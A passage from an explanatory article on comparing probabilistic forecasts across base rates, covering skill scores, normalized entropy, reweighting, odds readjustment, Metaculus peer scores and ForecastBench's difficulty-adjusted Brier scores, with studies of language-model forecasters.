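The stakes determine whether the low weight is a fault. If the rare events are dam failures, predicting them matters far more than predicting close elections, and a simple average is the wrong summary. But 50 questions with a base rate of 5% would include only two or three events, so a perfect record on them would be weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

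### Language models on mixed questions

Scores can vary far more between questions than between forecasters. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compares seven language models and attributes 85.2% of the variation in their Brier scores on individual questions to the question and 0.5% to the model. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on which questions it answered, and the study recommends reporting scores for different kinds of question separately. The result doesn't show that the models are equally good, because a surprising outcome worsens all their scores at once.

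The timing of the forecast matters too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) points out that an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the question closes. It therefore compares models with the market price at the time of each forecast, which is one way to adjust for difficulty.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a separate base-rate reference for each time period. The study divided 3,000 Polymarket questions into those that resolved by the end of 2024 and those that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. Six models released in 2024 and 2025 gave probabilities from the wording of each question alone.

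In the later period, the base-rate forecast had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a clear but modest improvement of 11% to 15%. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.210, which was not significantly better than the base-rate forecast, and the 7-billion-parameter version did worse, at 0.234. Li and colleagues intended the later questions to be ones whose answers could not have been in the Claude models' training data. But about 40% of the later questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its training data ended, and it still did no better than Sonnet 4.5.

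Scores varied more between topics than between Claude models. The largest gap between any two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. Some topic results are fragile, though. There were only 34 geopolitics questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on them, its worst result on any topic with at least 20 questions.

Li and colleagues don't report a base rate for each topic, so we can't tell whether a low score on a topic reflects good forecasting or outcomes that were mostly the same. The Claude models' lead over the base-rate forecast is hard to interpret for the same reason the islanders' skill is. If weather questions resolve "yes" less often than sports questions, a model could beat a forecast that uses one base rate for the whole period just by knowing that difference.

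## Ways to make scores comparable across base rates

Li and colleagues compared each model with the base rate of its own period, which is the most common way to correct for base rates. Other methods reweight the cases, alter the forecasts, or use only questions that both forecasters answered. Each method relies on different assumptions and allows a different comparison.

### Dividing by the entropy

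Companies that sell online ads predict how likely each user is to click on each one. Most users don't click, so even a model that knows only the average click rate gets a good log score. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) therefore divides a model's log score by the score of the base-rate forecast:

normalized entropy = log score ÷ H(b)

Lower normalized entropy is better, and the base-rate forecast scores 1. The log skill score is one minus normalized entropy, so the two measures carry the same information.

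If two models predict the same clicks, dividing by H(b) doesn't change their order or the percentage gap between their scores. It matters when the scores come from different sets of cases. In the town with frost on 1% of nights, Emma's log score of 0.111 looked excellent, but her normalized entropy there is almost 2, which means her score is almost twice as bad as the base-rate forecast's.

Normalized entropy still doesn't remove the whole effect of the base rate. The next table follows the forecaster who sees the same sky as Emma, clear before 80% of frosty nights and 20% of others, and readjusts to each town's base rate:

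| Base rate | Log score | Normalized entropy | Log skill score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.360 |
| 30% | 0.447 | 0.732 | 0.268 | 0.321 |
| 10% | 0.252 | 0.777 | 0.223 | 0.168 |
| 1% | 0.048 | 0.853 | 0.147 | 0.022 |

The forecaster reads the sky equally well in every town, yet from the first town to the third her log skill falls from 0.278 to 0.223 and her Brier skill falls by more than half.

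The drift occurs because frosts become more surprising as they get rarer, but looking at the sky provides hardly any more information about each one. The base-rate forecaster's total penalty divided by the number of frosts is 3.25 at a base rate of 10% and 5.60 at 1%. Looking at the sky reduces this figure by 0.73 at 10% and 0.82 at 1%, and the reduction levels off at about 0.83 as frost gets even rarer. The share of the penalty removed by looking at the sky therefore shrinks towards zero.

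A log skill of 0.278 also sounds worse than it is, since nobody who sees only the sky could do better. Skill scores measure progress towards perfect foresight, which is usually out of reach. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to them partly for this reason.

### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference forecast can also weaken a skill score's incentive for honest forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that if the reference uses the base rate of the same cases being scored, the Brier skill score is proper only in the limit of a very large sample. If the base rate comes from other data, such as earlier years, the reference score is a fixed number, and dividing by it keeps the Brier skill score proper.

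The log skill score has the same problem. Suppose a forecaster must give a probability of frost for each of the next ten nights. She thinks either one or five of the nights will have frost, with equal chances, and has no idea which nights. Her honest probability for each night is 30%.

| | If one night is frosty | If five are | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score if she says 30% | 0.441 | 0.780 | 0.611 |
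| Log score if she says 23% | 0.382 | 0.866 | 0.624 |
| Log skill if she says 30% | −0.358 | −0.126 | −0.242 |
| Log skill if she says 23% | −0.176 | −0.249 | −0.212 |

She gets a better expected log score by forecasting honestly, but a better expected skill score by saying 23%. The skill score divides her penalty by 0.325 if there is one frost and by 0.693 if there are five, so the same penalty lowers her skill more than twice as much in the milder spell. (Her skill is negative either way because the reference forecast is based on the actual number of frosts.) Over many such spells, the base rate would settle near 30% and her incentive to understate the chance of frost would fade.

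Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that an average of strictly proper penalties can't give every unskilled forecaster the same expected score. A forecaster who always gives the same probability is unskilled, but her expected score is best only when that probability equals the base rate. A forecaster can therefore have negative skill against the base-rate forecast and positive skill against random probabilities. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best unskilled forecast or comparing scores without mentioning skill.

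Using a ratio also introduces bias. Suppose A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4 one winter, and they swap scores the next. They did equally well overall, but A's skill relative to B is 0.5 in the first winter and −1 in the second, which averages −0.25. Wheatcroft simulated pairs of equally good forecasters and found this bias in the skill-score versions of both the log and Brier scores when samples were small. The difference between two scores did not have this bias.

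He recommends reporting the difference between the forecast's score and the score from always forecasting the base rate. With the log score, dividing this difference by ln 2 gives the bits of information gained per case. Observing the sky provides 0.278 bits a night in the town with frost on half of nights, and 0.105 bits where the base rate is 10%. The difference fairly measures how much a signal helps in one place, but it changes with the base rate even more than the log skill score does.

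### Reweighting events and non-events

We can also split each record into its loss on events and loss on non-events, and recombine them at a common base rate b*:

score at b* = b* × L1 + (1 − b*) × L0

This is the same as giving each event a weight of b*/b and each non-event a weight of (1 − b*)/(1 − b). At a common base rate of 20%, Emma's losses of 1.665 on events and 0.095 on non-events give a score of 0.409 whichever town they come from, so moving doesn't make her forecasts look worse.

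The method assumes label shift, which is safest to assume when someone has changed the proportions on purpose. As Flores and colleagues note, developers often train medical models on data with a more even balance of sick and healthy patients than doctors will see. If the developers picked patients at random within each group, label shift holds by design, and reweighting shows how the model would score at the true prevalence.

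Under case-mix shift, reweighting can give a misleading score. The doctor whose forecasts of 10% and 50% were always correct scored 0.509 in the evenly mixed clinic, where the base rate was 30%. If we reweight her record from the clinic where nine-tenths of patients were at low risk to that base rate, we get 0.616, slightly worse than the 0.611 for giving every patient 30%. Here we should instead hold the shares of low-risk and high-risk patients constant, by scoring each group separately and averaging the two scores. With equal weights for the two groups, this gives 0.509 for both samples.

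Reweighting also needs enough events. If we use 100 of Emma's nights at home to estimate her score at a base rate of 50%, about ten frosts supply half the weight, and the standard error is about 0.15. With 100 nights in a town that has frost on half of them, the standard error would be 0.07.

The choice of b* can determine which forecaster scores better, as it would for Emma and Finn. The natural choice is the base rate where people will use the forecasts, and it is best to choose it before seeing the scores. If an evaluator publishes L1 and L0, readers can choose their own b*.

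### Readjusting the forecasts

Reweighting leaves the forecasts as they were. Readjustment changes them to what the forecaster would have said if she had expected a different base rate:

new odds = old odds × [b*/(1 − b*)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of frost after seeing the sky are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more likely that sky is before a frosty night than before a frost-free one. Under label shift, this multiplier is the same everywhere, so only the starting odds need to change.

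For example, Emma says 30.8% after a clear sky, which is odds of 4 to 9. Changing the base rate from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by 9, giving 4 to 1, or 80%. Her 2.7% after a cloudy sky becomes 20%. In the town with frost on half of all nights, these adjusted forecasts improve her log score from 0.880 to 0.500.

That 0.500 measures how good her signal is for someone who knows the local base rate, and no longer measures how good her stated forecasts were. A council that salted its roads only when she gave frost at least a 50% chance would have left them unsalted in every frost, because her forecasts never exceeded 30.8%.

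Once we readjust their forecasts to the same base rate, Emma and Finn give identical forecasts, so they tie on log score, as they always did on AUC. To compare signals recorded in different towns, we have to reweight the cases as well as readjust the forecasts. Emma's record from any town then gives a log score of 0.500 at a base rate of 50%.

Readjustment needs less data than full recalibration because it doesn't require matched forecasts and outcomes from the new place. It requires the new base rate and the one the forecaster originally assumed. For a statistical model, the original is usually the base rate in its training data, but people seldom state theirs. Readjustment also doesn't correct overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster says 99% and 1% when the evidence supports 80% and 20%. Adjusting her forecasts from a base rate of 50% to one of 10% gives 92% and 0.1%, when the right answers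 are 31% and 3%.

Readjusting forecasts can also make them worse if the shift is of the wrong kind. The doctor's forecasts of 10% and 50% were still correct after her clinic's base rate fell from 30% to 14%. Readjusting them for the new base rate would change them to 4% and 28% and worsen her log score from 0.362 to 0.403.

### Averaging over a range of base rates

Developers may not know the base rate where people will use a model. In their paper on clinical evaluation, Flores and colleagues propose averaging the score over a range of plausible base rates, while holding fixed how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The earlier tamoxifen example instead kept the base rate fixed and averaged over decision thresholds.

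An evaluator first asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible base rates. For each base rate in that range, the evaluator adjusts the forecasts, reweights the cases to match, and calculates the net benefit of acting on the adjusted forecasts. These net benefits are then averaged, with base rates weighted evenly on the log-odds scale. In a range from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about half of the weight therefore falls below one in 1,000.

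The log score provides a shortcut. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the average share of wrong decisions is

(excess L1 + excess L0) ÷ (log-odds of highest base rate − log-odds of lowest)

The excess losses are calculated from forecasts that have been readjusted to a base rate of 50% and then clipped to the range from one minus the highest base rate to one minus the lowest. Each excess loss is the L1 or L0 of these forecasts minus what a perfect forecaster would get after the same clipping. For unequal costs, one minus the decision threshold replaces the 50%, and the scale factor is different.

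This example uses the sky signal with base rates from 10% to 50%. At a base rate of 50%, the forecasts are 80% and 20%. Clipping them to between 50% and 90% raises the 20% forecast to 50% and leaves the 80% forecast unchanged.

| | Clipped forecasts | Perfect forecaster, clipped | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.212 |
| L0 | 0.876 | 0.693 | 0.183 |

The excesses add up to 0.395. Dividing by 2.197, the width of the range in log-odds, gives an average error rate of 18%. We can check this directly. Where frost occurs on fewer than 20% of nights, the user does best to always predict no frost, so she is wrong as often as frost occurs. Above 20%, she follows the sky and is wrong on 20% of nights.

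Unlike AUC, this score penalizes miscalibration. A forecaster who sees the same sky but says 95% and 5% at a base rate of 50% still has an AUC of 0.80. Her average error rate is 20%, because her overconfidence leads users to rely on the sky even where frost is rare. Miscalibration outside the chosen range doesn't affect the score.

Flores and colleagues also show that a calibrated forecaster's AUC equals the average share of correct decisions after readjustment, taken over base rates determined by the forecaster's own forecasts. For the sky signal, these base rates are 20% and 80%. At both, the best use of the sky gives the right answer on 80% of nights, which matches the AUC of 0.80. (The theorem as printed has an extra factor of one half, which would give a perfect forecaster an AUC of 0.5.) For a forecaster with different forecasts, the average uses different base rates, which is Hand's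 objection with base rates in place of costs.

Flores and colleagues give a real example in which APACHE IV, a standard severity score, is used to predict hospital deaths among intensive-care patients. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the predictions were badly miscalibrated for the first group and almost perfectly calibrated for the second. Averaging over base rates put both effects in the same units, so they could be weighed against each other. The difference in plain accuracy came entirely from the groups' different death rates, and at equal base rates the predictions were consistently less accurate for African American patients.

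Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to support a general conclusion about the severity score. About 10% of the patients died and about 10% were African American, so only around one in 100 was an African American who died. Label shift is also doubtful here, because predicting death from a patient's condition is prognosis rather than diagnosis.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

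If we pair two forecasters' penalties question by question, as in the tests described earlier, neither can gain from an easier set. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance when he tested systems built on language models. (This is Kevin Murphy, a computer scientist, and not the Murphy who split the Brier score.)

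His results show how much pairing can change a comparison. The systems answered questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute that compares language models with people. Its headline measure is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and always saying 50% gets 50. Murphy's own system, BLF, answered two sets of questions, while two rivals had each answered only one:

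| | First set | Second set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 71.9 | 74.9 | 73.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.5 | not entered | |
| Foresight-32B | not entered | 69.3 | |

BLF's combined score is 2.8 points above Grok's, but on the questions they share the gap is only 1.4, which could easily be due to chance. BLF's lead over Foresight grows from 4.0 points to 5.6 on shared questions and is clearly significant. BLF did better on the second set than on the first, so its combined score overstated its lead over Grok and understated its lead over Foresight. Pairing can't be used to compare Grok with Foresight, because they had no questions in common.

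The forecasting site Metaculus publishes two scores based on the log score, both with higher numbers better. For a yes-or-no question, if a forecaster gave probability p to what happened,

baseline score = 100 × (1 + ln p ÷ ln 2)

peer score = 100 × average of (ln p − ln p of each other forecaster)

The baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a correct forecast made with certainty. Its average is 100 times the log skill score relative to a constant 50% forecast. The score is proper, but it doesn't correct for base rates. If it rains on 10% of days, forecasting 10% every day scores 53 on average.

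The peer score compares her log score with other people's on the same question. If she gave 60% to what happened and three others gave 50%, 40% and 20%, her peer score is 56. An outcome that surprises everyone barely lowers her peer score, because the others' log scores fall too. If the others all forecast the base rate, her peer score is 100 times her gain in log score over that forecast. For the sky signal, that averages 19 points at a base rate of 50% and 7 at 10%, so peer scores still depend on which questions she answers. They also depend on who else answers, so an average forecaster can get a good peer score by choosing questions that mostly attract beginners.

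Metaculus has also run head-to-head contests between bots and professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals' for four quarters:

| Quarter | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

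A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. The comparison is fair within each quarter. The trend across quarters is much harder to interpret, because the questions changed every quarter and the intervals are so wide that chance could explain it.

### Estimating how hard each question was

Forecasters who choose their own questions, or compete in different years, may share too few for pairing. *An IRT forecasting model* borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate students' ability and the difficulty of test items together. ForecastBench uses a simpler adjustment, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, introduced in 2025:

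adjusted score = average of (squared error − difficulty of the question)

Half of the questions come from prediction sites. For these, the main leaderboard sets difficulty equal to the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, according to an analysis of the scoring code by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The adjusted score is then the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's. The other questions come from data series such as share prices and have no prediction market. For these, ForecastBench fits a two-way fixed effects model, in which each squared error is the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question.

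Such a model can compare forecasters who share no questions. Suppose human forecasters have a Brier score of 0.08 on one set of questions, where an old language model has 0.13. On a later set, the old language model has 0.16 and a new one has 0.11. The old language model is 0.05 worse than the humans on the first set and 0.05 worse than the new one on the second, so the humans and the new language model get equal adjusted scores, although their raw scores differ by 0.03.

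That inference assumes the old model was as good on the later questions as on the earlier ones. If its knowledge was out of date by then, the later questions would look harder, and the new model better, than they really were. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding a model from the difficulty estimates starting a year after its training data ends. For market questions, the similar assumption is that prices were about as accurate in one period as in another.

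Both versions also assume that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's penalty. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's squared error rose by 1, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. Subtracting the market's full error therefore favours forecasters who answered questions on which the market's error was large. The effect was much weaker among the strongest forecasters. Correcting for it moved the human experts' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

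ForecastBench computes its published index by adding the average difficulty of all its questions to the adjusted score and then applying the Brier Index formula. The index therefore shifts over time as the average difficulty changes. The experts' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from July 2024 and their adjusted score stayed the same. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty, which had risen by 37%. Indices are comparable only if they come from the same day.

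The Brier Index also gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. With a single question, it rewards exaggeration just as the absolute error does. With ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench uses hundreds. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called the index strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, then corrected themselves in March 2026. The index takes the square root after averaging, so it ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted scores.

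The comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, interests people most and relies most heavily on these assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and the institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* raises the same objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison on shared questions.

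The adjustment is still much better than comparing raw scores. Dominus cites simulations by ForecastBench's makers in which the difficulty-adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Those figures depend on how the simulations generated difficulty, so they may not carry over exactly to real questions.

### Matching the method to the comparison

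Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* advises committing to a scoring method before the results are known, because afterwards you can usually find one that supports the answer you prefer. This is good advice given how many methods there are.

| Method | Comparison it permits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Skill score or normalized entropy | A forecaster with a reference on the same cases | A reference based on other data, or a large sample |
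| Reweighting L1 and L0 | The same stated forecasts at a common base rate | Label shift and enough events |
| Readjusting the odds and reweighting | Signals recorded at different base rates | Label shift and a known original base rate |
| Bounded log score | Models for use across a range of base rates | Label shift, and users who know their local base rate |
| Scoring within groups | Forecasters whose samples mix the groups differently | Groups with similar cases in each sample, and enough cases in each |
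| Paired differences | Two forecasters on the same questions | Enough shared questions |
| Baseline score | A forecaster with a constant 50% | Shared questions, if comparing two forecasters |
| Peer score | A forecaster with others on the same questions | Similar opponents and questions, if comparing averages |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | Forecasters with few or no shared questions | A market or other forecasters to link them, and difficulty that affects everyone equally |
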